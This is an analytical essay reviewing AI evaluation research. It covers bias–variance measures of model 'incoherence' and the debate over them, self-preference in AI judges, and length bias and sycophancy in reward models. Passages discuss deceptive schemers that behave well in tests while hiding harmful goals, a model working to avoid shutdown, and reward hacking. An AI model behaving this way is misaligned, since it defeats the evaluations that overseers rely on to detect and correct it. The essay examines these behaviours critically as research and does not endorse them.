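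This conclusion depends on what the two quantities represent. The models always chose their most probable next token, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The variance is therefore scatter between different starting points. The bias is also ambiguous. Small models followed the correct path for a while and then got stuck far from the target, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they were heading for a different one.

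### From a consistent error to a wrong goal

RobertM makes this point about the small models by distinguishing ability from propensity. A model lacks the ability if it can't produce the right result, and it lacks the propensity if it could but tends to do something else. Only the second resembles the misalignment that worries safety researchers. In reply, one of the researchers questioned the distinction, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

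The reply is correct about the behaviour, but the two causes lead to different predictions. If a model always gives the wrong boiling point because it never learned the right one, telling it the right one should fix the error. If the error serves some goal, the model may keep giving the wrong figure even after someone corrects it. Measuring bias and variance cannot separate these cases, because both produce the same wrong answer in every run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of AI agents from 11 model families, interprets consistent failure in the opposite way from Hägele and colleagues. It treats tasks that an agent fails in every run as a sign of missing capability, and tasks with mixed results as a sign of unreliability.

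The targets in the study are also a poor stand-in for human values. The target for a GPQA question is the correct answer, and a model with a harmful goal would usually have no reason to get it wrong. The calculation assumes that every answer key is right, so a model that always gives the true answer counts as biased if a key contains a mistake. The safety questions come closer to values, because their target is the answer that the test's creators consider safe. But they record what a model writes about itself in a test, and the model may act differently in real tasks.

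A goal would also show up across tasks, but the study calculates bias separately for each question. Suppose a model tries to avoid being switched off, using a different method in each run. A measure that compares these methods would show high variance, even though they all have the same aim. Conversely, a model that makes a different factual mistake on each of 100 questions, and repeats each mistake in every run, has high bias but no discernible goal. To find a goal, researchers would have to check whether errors on different tasks favour the same outcome.

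Hägele and colleagues recognise that bias has more than one source. In their discussion they divide it into two parts:

bias = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC

BIAS_MESA is the average deviation of a model's behaviour from its training objective. The name comes from "mesa-optimiser", a term for a trained system that itself pursues an objective, which may differ from its training objective. BIAS_SPEC, or value misspecification, is the deviation of the training objective from the one people intended.

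Suppose a company wants a scheduling assistant to leave 30 minutes between meetings, but the training objective mistakenly rewards gaps of 10 minutes. After training, the assistant leaves 11 minutes on average, with a variance of 4. BIAS_MESA is 11 − 10 = 1, BIAS_SPEC is 10 − 30 = −20, and the total bias is −19.

| Target | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective (10 minutes) | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
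| Intended objective (30 minutes) | 361 | 4 | 0.01 |

The assistant behaves the same way in both rows, but its failures look mostly random when compared with the training objective and almost entirely systematic when compared with the company's intention. More training on the same objective would move the assistant slightly further from that intention. If it learned to always leave exactly 10 minutes, its variance and BIAS_MESA would be zero, but its squared error against the intended target would rise from 365 to 400.

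The researchers believe that misspecification was not a meaningful problem in their tasks. That is reasonable for exam questions and probably for most software tests, but it means the experiments provide almost no evidence about BIAS_SPEC. The researchers worry that BIAS_SPEC would come to dominate wherever the training objective is poorly specified, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. Their argument is plausible, and the scheduling example illustrates it, but they did not test it.

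The paper therefore supports two forecasts. If the objective is right, failures on long tasks may be mostly inconsistent, but if it is wrong, a more capable model will fail more consistently. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues recommend that researchers give relatively more attention to misspecified goals and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its training reward. They call these problems "the bias term", but the paper treats them as only one part of bias, and its experiments did not measure that part.

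### The dispute over "incoherence"

Most of the criticism on LessWrong concerned the other half of the comparison. RobertM mainly objects that the paper and its publicity use "incoherence" for the share of error due to variance, then draw conclusions from the word's everyday meaning. A broken program that gives the same output for every input has an error-incoherence of 0, so it would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as highly incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it couldn't pursue harmful goals effectively.

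One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken program. On the second example, they replied that the model would be in a much better position than one with mostly biased errors, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. This is an advantage if variance means the model switches between goals. But a high ratio alone doesn't establish that advantage, since a model that sabotages one run in ten in the same way also has a high ratio.

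Variation can also be desirable. Another commenter observed that in some games the best strategy is to choose moves at random, and that a writer who uses a language model for fiction would find perfectly repeatable output useless. The ratio makes sense where there is one right result, as in the exams and software tests, but not where playing well requires variation, as in poker.

RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. The researchers disagree, because a schemer consistently achieves an outcome that nobody intended and so falls under bias. That is true if the measurements include the times when it acts on that goal. But during tests, a successful schemer would behave as its developers hoped, and its few errors could be ordinary mistakes with high variance.

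One participant defended the link between variance and safety with an argument that the paper does not develop. A highly capable system with the wrong goal would be good at achieving that goal, so it should usually fail in the same way. Varied failures would be evidence against the idea that capable models are competently pursuing wrong goals. The argument works best for tasks in which a wrong goal would give the system a reason to fail, which excludes most exam questions. Even this participant described the results as extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

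The paper also makes a theoretical argument that systems optimising a fixed goal are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems that change step by step, so developers should not expect AI systems to become optimisers without considerable effort. RobertM's answer, written by a Claude model, is that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and developers have built them. One of the researchers agreed, saying the point was that almost every useful property takes hard work. But then rarity is no reason to think that training a model to pursue a goal is harder than training it to pursue the right one.

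One of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher distinguished this property from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run are related. In the same reply, the researcher agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. According to another reply, the team had written the blog post hastily and parts of it were sloppy.

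The revised post uses the term "error incoherence" and explains that it describes the composition of errors, not how often they occur. It replaces a claim about "supercoherence" with the narrower statement that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors. It also adds a warning that the method needs well-defined targets and so can reveal little about hidden goals. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" in most places, although its abstract still uses "incoherence".

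The researchers still defend the general approach because they expect trends measured in current models to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. One objection is that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long tasks reliably. The researchers reply that this work reduces the total error without targeting the balance between bias and variance. This reply fairly describes what the ratio measures, but it also means that the ratio could stay high while failures of both kinds became rare.

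Because the critics had objected mainly to "incoherence", the team corrected that word in the revision and left "bias" almost unchanged. The post's summary still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", and it describes an error-incoherence of 0 as analogous to the classic misalignment risk. RobertM's distinction between ability and propensity applies to bias, but the changes to the post do not address it.

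### Which findings survive

The evidence supports a correlation between longer runs and less consistent errors, most strongly on GPQA and SWE-bench. The benefit of averaging also holds, since it follows mathematically for independent runs. The mixed results on model size fit the paper's modest claim that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent. The stronger suggestion that greater intelligence makes systems less coherent does not have enough support.

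*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. Much more accurate models still gave inconsistent results across runs and were sensitive to how users phrased their requests. These findings support testing a model several times on the same task before relying on it, but they do not confirm the trends in error-incoherence because the study used its own measures.

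The forecast that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of unintended goals is still speculative. A better test would give a model tasks it has shown it can do, where doing them badly could serve a particular unintended goal, and count how often its failures serve that goal. This would distinguish a model that fails in one run out of ten, always in ways that serve the same goal, from one that fails equally often without favouring any outcome.

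## Whether AI judges favour their own answers

When an AI judge compares its own answer with another model's, it often votes for its own, which researchers call self-preference bias. Developers use AI judges to rank models and choose training data, so such a bias could inflate a model's ranking or train later models to imitate the judge. But the votes alone do not establish bias. The judge's answers may be better, or the judge may be guessing because it can't tell which answer is right.

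### From vote counts to narcissism

The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model chose between its own summary of an article and one by a person or another model. The researchers asked for each choice twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the results. The models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

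"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tests whether a model prefers a text because it wrote it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to get better or worse at this task, their self-preference rose and fell with their ability to recognise their own summaries. In a further test, each summary was labelled with its source, and swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two datasets.

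Their own claims were cautious. They used "self" in what they called a prosaic sense, to mean only that the same model wrote and judged the summary. They described their evidence as initial and said they had not controlled for the quality of the summaries. As indirect evidence that quality was not the whole explanation, they pointed out that the rates at which two judges picked their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 picks its own summaries over GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases, and GPT-3.5 makes the same choices, GPT-3.5 should pick its own in only 30%.

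This argument assumes that both judges can tell good summaries from bad ones. Suppose one model's summaries are better in 80% of cases. If that model judges accurately and the other guesses, the first picks its own summaries 80% of the time and the second 50%. These rates add up to 130%, although neither judge favours itself. Guessing was a real possibility in this experiment, because when the order of the summaries changed, Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and GPT-4 25%.

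Other researchers used stronger language. Liu, Moosavi and Lin had already titled a 2023 paper *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists "LLM Narcissism" among the known problems with AI judges, though it explains the problem as a tendency to give higher scores to text that resembles what the judge would be likely to write. Some researchers also took self-preference as evidence of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

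### Comparing votes with gold labels

The first correction was to compare a judge's votes with gold labels, the verdicts that a study treats as correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a set of tests determines which answers are right. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, 96.6% of the votes that the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, cast for its own answers were correct.

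That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a strong model's own answer is usually right, so even a judge that always voted for itself would usually be justified. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as gold labels. To measure favouritism, it subtracted the win rate that the gold labels gave a judge from the win rate that the judge gave itself. In a contest with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The gold labels gave it 54.5%, so it had underrated itself. Comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested slight favouritism, because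 Llama gave Qwen 50.0%.

Small, weak models looked worst in this study. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The other study found the problem mainly in strong models.

### Legitimate and illegitimate self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, provide a decomposition that helps explain the conflict. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the rate at which a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the rate at which it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. The measured bias is the judge's overall rate of votes for itself minus its accuracy, which here means the share of comparisons that its answers deserve to win. It splits into two parts:

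measured bias = (1 − accuracy) × ILSP − accuracy × (1 − LSP)

The first part is credit that the judge gives itself without earning it. The second is credit that it earns but doesn't give itself.

Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.6 and votes for itself 90% of the time when its answer is right and 40% of the time when its answer is wrong. Overall, it votes for itself at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so the measured bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The formula gives the same result, 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

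A judge that picks winners by coin toss has an LSP and ILSP of 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 minus its accuracy. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons, its measured bias is 0.42, about the same as the smallest Qwen model's. If they deserve to win 80%, its measured bias is −0.30, and it appears biased against its own answers. The score that Chen, Wang and colleagues used can therefore be high just because a judge writes poor answers and can't recognise better ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking separately at cases where the judge was wrong, but a judge that tossed a coin would still choose its own answer in half of those.

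### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

The missing comparison is how the judge treats another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues took each case in which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and looked for other models whose answers were also worse than that reference. They replaced the judge's answer with one of these, called a proxy, and asked the judge to choose again. The question is as hard as before, but neither answer is now the judge's own.

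excess self-preference = rate of votes for its own inferior answers − rate of votes for other models' inferior answers

Suppose the judge in the example backs another model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Then only 5 of the 40 points are specific to its own answers. These cases make up 40% of all comparisons, so the excess adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the measured bias. The other 0.08 would remain even if the judge treated its own wrong answers the same as other models' wrong answers.

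Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments: the 2024 summarisation study, the two studies from 2025, and a reading-comprehension test from research on whether rewording an answer hides its authorship. The table gives some of their results, with the proxy rates calculated from the published differences.

| Judge and task | Inferior answers | Votes for its own | Votes for a proxy | Excess (points) | Significant excess |
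|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 2,259 | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 690 | 42.4% | 39.3% | +3.1 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | Yes |
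| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | No |

The first row suggests that the smallest Qwen model, which had looked the most biased, was choosing almost at random. Some of the larger models still showed a substantial excess, which fits the earlier finding that strong models tend to favour their own answers even when those answers are wrong.

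The study's abstract and introduction describe its main figure, 89.6%, differently. According to the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that these examples contain nearly all of the effect. The introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite. The full results, which show how far the control reduces ILSP for each of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, support the introduction. The average reduction is 89.6% over the 50 combinations that don't involve summarisation, and 93.5% over all 54.

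The underlying rates are easier to interpret than the average percentage reduction, because a reduction exceeds 100% whenever a judge is harder on its own wrong answers than on other models'. Across the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own inferior answers about 39% of the time and for proxies about 34% of the time, a difference of just under 5 points.

The excess varies a lot around that average. It is still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, where it averages about 10 points, although this figure is somewhat too high because it includes only significant results. Some of the other combinations don't rule out an effect. On mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points, but it had given only 29 inferior answers, too few for the excess to reach significance.

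### Other explanations for the remainder

A judge can back its own wrong answer because it makes the same factual mistake when judging as when answering. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" and later votes for "Sydney" over "Canberra". If the proxy's answer is "Melbourne", the judge will probably reject it, and the control will show an excess even though the judge would have backed "Sydney" whoever had written it.

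To test whether shared mistakes explain the remaining excess, Roytburg and colleagues kept only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the mathematics, factual and programming tasks, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. It was zero or negative for the other eight judges. Shared mistakes therefore don't explain all of the remaining excess for those three models, which must be responding to something in the wording or reasoning of their own answers.

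The control works less well when answers differ by degree. Two summaries can both be worse than the same reference even if one is much better than the other. In the summarisation experiment, GPT-4's proxies came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4 may have voted for these summaries more often than for its own because they were better. The negative result therefore neither supports nor refutes the 2024 finding. Across all the experiments, the judges' win rates correlated with their proxies' at 0.85, so the mismatch between judge and proxy is probably smaller in the other experiments.

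The control also changes the evidence about a proposed remedy, which is to have judges write out their reasoning before voting. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they did this. Roytburg and colleagues found that the excess was lower with written reasoning for all five judges on factual questions, but higher for three of the five on mathematics.

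### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers.

The obvious measure of favouritism, a judge's support for its own family's answers minus its support for other families' answers, had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of the family's answers. The Qwen judge looked partial, giving Qwen answers 62.0% support and other families' answers 46.0% on average, but Qwen's answers were also the best of the four families. The Yi judge looked neutral, at 49.7% and 50.1%, but Yi's answers were the weakest.

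The solution is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's answers 42.1%, and each family's own judge gave it 7.6 points more. This advantage averaged 6.7 points across all four families and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues also had people judge some of the comparisons, and using their verdicts to control for quality did not weaken the effect.

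Unreliable judging is harder to rule out. A judge that guessed would give Yi's answers 50% support, which is about what the Yi judge gave them. Gemma's results are better evidence of self-favouring, because its answers received 45.9% support from the other judges and 54.3% from the Gemma judge. Guessing could move support from 45.9% towards 50%, but not past it.

Familiarity may account for much of the family effect. Judges assigned about twice the probability, on average, to tokens in text from their own family. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore favour its own family's answers, even without recognising who wrote them. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of the effect that familiarity causes.

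### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer over an equal one regardless of which was shown first. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer when comparing two other models.

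Eight models chose their own answers significantly more often than their baselines, and nine chose them less often. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

Yang, Hu and colleagues call capable judges that favour their own answers "Machiavellian", meaning that they can recognise quality but strategically favour their own work. The baseline can't support that description. Either of the two outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline depends essentially on how often the judge makes the same choice when the order changes. It doesn't correct for the judge's general preferences, so a judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them will appear to favour itself, even if it likes everyone else's bullet points just as much.

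### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale.

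Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. An advantage of 0.18 points remained, but it disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A separate analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

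Next, the researchers chose selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Six of them both raised their scores for these selections and lowered their scores for those labelled as another model's, compared with their ratings without labels.

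A second test with full research proposals also found a label effect, but it varied by criterion. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored higher for novelty and lower for feasibility.

These results support the 2024 study's finding that swapped labels can reverse a preference. They don't show that self-recognition causes self-preference when there are no labels, because a judge can respond to a statement about authorship without being able to recognise its own work. The story task may also have removed the stylistic cues that would make recognition possible.

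### A missing control and a misleading word

Studies exaggerated the size of self-preference mainly because they lacked controls. Researchers would have obtained the same inflated numbers if they had called it "votes for the judge's own answers", and they would still have needed gold labels and other models' wrong answers to interpret them.

The vocabulary encouraged readers to infer motives from a judge's votes. "Self-preference bias" suggests partiality, and "narcissism" and "Machiavellian" add a motive. Someone who accepts that motive has less reason to ask whether the judge was guessing. Panickssery and colleagues explicitly avoided claims about self-awareness, but they hypothesised that judges prefer their own answers because they recognise them, which is still a claim about why judges vote as they do.

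The measured bias is still useful as a statistical quantity. If the estimand is the share of comparisons that a model deserves to win, the judge in the earlier example overstates it by 10 points whatever the cause, and a ranking based on that judge's votes will carry the same error. Calling the judge partial is a normative claim, because it means the judge broke a rule that equally bad answers should be treated equally. Only 2 of the 10 points are evidence for that claim. Hiding authorship or using a judge from another family may reduce partiality, but a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones needs to be replaced, or its scores corrected for its known error rate.

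### When the gold labels come from other models

Gold labels made by models can introduce errors of their own. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared theirs with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers. The win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but the individual verdicts agreed only 74% of the time. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a win rate but not in the ILSP, which depends on knowing which answers were worse.

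Suppose an impartial judge votes for 90% of the answers that are really better and 30% of those that are really worse. If 20% of its own answers labelled inferior are in fact better, its ILSP will be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 instead of 0.30. The swap control removes this error if the labels are equally unreliable for the proxies. But if only 10% of the proxies' answers labelled inferior are in fact better, the judge will vote for those answers 36% of the time. It will then show an excess of 6 points, more than the average in the study, without favouring itself. The error rates could differ in this way if the models that supply the labels underrate the judge's style, for instance because it writes shorter answers than they do.

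Agreement between the labelling models is weak evidence that their quality labels are right, since they may favour the same kinds of answers. Another problem is that Yang, Hu and colleagues treated answers as equal in quality when their average scores were within 0.25 points, even though the two scoring models differed by more than that on about half of the answers. When three experts grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs.

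Human labels are imperfect as well. Awuni and colleagues used verdicts from two annotators, who agreed on 66.5% of items. On open-ended requests, some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in what people want, in which case no single label is correct.

Tasks with answer keys avoid most of these difficulties, and they produced some of the largest remaining effects, including the 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions. Labels made by models therefore can't explain all of the remaining effect. The size of that effect on open-ended requests is still uncertain, and Roytburg and colleagues recommend human gold labels for future tests.

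## Long answers and agreement with the user

Reward models and AI judges often favour long answers, which researchers call length bias or verbosity bias. Language models also often agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Favouring length or deferring to a user is sometimes justified, because a long answer may include a step that the reader needs, and a user who objects may have information that the model lacks. A study that reports bias therefore has to specify how much weight length or a user's opinion deserves, and researchers have chosen very different standards.

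### How reward models learn to favour length

People who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) used a test set in which people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model given only the answers' lengths would fit this by scoring the longer answer ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, above the shorter one. It would then pick the same answer as people in 58% of pairs.

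Real reward models learn this shortcut along with better cues. The researchers built one from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and calculated how often it matched people's choices on each type of pair.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| After debiasing | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

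The standard model's overall accuracy depends partly on long answers winning most comparisons. When people preferred the shorter answer, a second reward model, built from Gemma2-9B, agreed with them only 48% of the time.

To remove the shortcut, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then retrained the reward model to match people's choices while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the network's predictions. The predicted reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so a fixed penalty per token that suited short answers would penalize long ones too heavily.

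They also used the reward models to label comparisons and trained language models on the labels. With labels from the debiased Qwen reward model, average answer length fell from 254 to 174 tokens. GPT-4 preferred these answers over reference answers 67.3% of the time, up from 61.7% with labels from the standard reward model. Since GPT-4 itself tends to favour long answers, an improvement with shorter answers is good evidence that something other than length got better.

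The method aims for zero correlation between reward and length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the correlation is zero in human preferences, because people often like detail and sometimes ask for it. If the true correlation is positive, removing all of it creates an error in the opposite direction. The comparisons can't settle the question, because behaviour alone can't separate mistakes from preferences. A person who values detail and a person who mistakes length for effort may make the same choices. The length bias in GRPO's training objective is a separate problem, since it arises without any human comparisons.

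### Padding and missing content

To test whether a judge favours length or content, researchers can vary them separately. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges two sets of answer pairs. The first set had 50 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the judges, wrote the short answers and then expanded them without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. The second set had 25 pairs, each with a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length.

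For the expanded pairs, the score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer text minus the share favoring the shorter one. A judge that called every pair a tie would score 0.

| Judge | Preference for the longer text (expanded pairs) | Chose the complete answer (cut pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
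| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A judge that chose by length alone would also pick the complete answer every time, so the cut pairs provide little information about the first three judges. They provide more about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the longer text when it had more content but showed no clear preference when it was only wordier. Claude's score of −0.12 is a margin of six votes out of 50, which could easily be chance. The tests date from spring 2025, so the results apply to older models.

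Soumik assumes that a tie is the correct verdict on every expanded pair. But nobody asked people which version they preferred, and a fuller explanation can help a beginner without adding any facts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was also shorter than the original.

Soumik did compare the judges with people on formatting. Given 30 pairs with the same content, two annotators chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish the human rate, especially as they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But this kind of comparison measures how far judges depart from readers' preferences, rather than from a tie, as the length test does.

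The study also tested ways to improve the judges. In one method, the judges reasoned step by step, scored each answer against a list of criteria and repeated the comparison in the opposite order. On a separate benchmark, this raised agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it also shifted both judges towards longer text on the expanded pairs, from −0.12 to +0.14 for Claude and from +0.24 to +0.36 for Gemini. The method may have improved their judgment enough to outweigh a growing length bias, or people may value some of the elaboration that Soumik counts as padding. Human verdicts on the expanded pairs would help decide between these explanations.

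### Removing the length signal from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a narrower standard. They allow rewards to vary with length in general, but not between equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

One study tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordy version of the right answer (477 words). The study measured how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

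The researchers then tried to remove the length signal. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for wordy answers and for concise ones separately, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. If p is the unit vector in that direction, the corrected list is h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p.

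| Reward model | Accuracy with concise right answers, before and after | Accuracy with wordy right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer reward models penalised wordy answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the length signal significantly improved three of these models on wordy answers. The small gain for the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, could be due to chance.

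DeBERTa, an older model, lost 37 points. It couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7% came almost entirely from favouring longer answers, which happened to work because every long answer in the test was right. The correction succeeded by the researchers' standard, since it shrank the gap between wordy and concise answers from 34 points to 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy on wordy answers would conclude that it had ruined the model.

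The results were different on open-ended requests. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt, once with a correction fitted to this kind of text and once without. An automatic evaluation that adjusts for length then compared the two picks. DeBERTa's corrected picks won 54.4% of the time, and three of the newer models also improved. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had gained the most on mathematics, got worse, and its corrected picks won only 46.2% of the time. Length may carry useful information in some tasks and not in others, so a result on mathematics problems does not show whether a correction will help elsewhere.

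Whether correction made the AllenAI model more or less biased also depends on the standard. On a general benchmark, the model's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.37 with length, and the correction fitted to mathematics problems raised this to 0.44. If the goal is zero correlation, as in Zhao and colleagues' method, the correction made the model more biased. By Fein and colleagues' standard, it removed most of the bias, cutting the penalty for wordiness from 25 points to 6.

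### When reward models merely differ

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of its preferences may come from that model. Fein and colleagues looked for such preferences in writing style. They used ten language models to calculate the probability of each of 4,800 answers, and counted an answer as typical of one model if that model gave it a higher probability than the others. They checked whether rewards rose or fell as answers became more typical of a model.

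Two of the reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, were trained the same way but from different base models. Both gave lower rewards to text typical of Llama 2 13B, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.09. DeBERTa gave such text higher rewards, with a correlation of +0.14. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

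The researchers describe these correlations as contamination of the reward. The correlations alone don't establish this, because answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B might be better. The mathematics test compared equally correct answers, but the style test did not control for quality. If one reward model scores a style higher and another scores it lower, they can't both match a single correct ranking, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Agreement among all five models doesn't show that they are right either, since they may share the same unjustified preference.

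The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose two reward models are trained on the same comparisons but start from different base models. When people ask for career advice, one gives higher scores to replies that stress independence, and the other to replies that stress duty to family. Developers would want to know this, because the choice of base model could be affecting the advice users get. But the difference is value misspecification only relative to a stated target, such as the views of the intended users or a policy of neutrality between the two values. If the target permits both kinds of advice, neither model is misspecified.

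### Reward bias substitution

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named for cases in which a correction for one bias shifts training towards other features that the reward model also overvalues.

In an invented example, a reward model gives one extra point for a long answer and one for a confident answer. A language model can write long hedged answers, short hedged answers or short confident ones. RLHF with a β of 1 multiplies each starting probability by e^reward and rescales. The developer then removes the point for length and retrains from the same starting probabilities.

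| Starting mix (long hedged / short hedged / short confident) | Confident answers with length rewarded | Confident answers after the correction |
|---|---|---|
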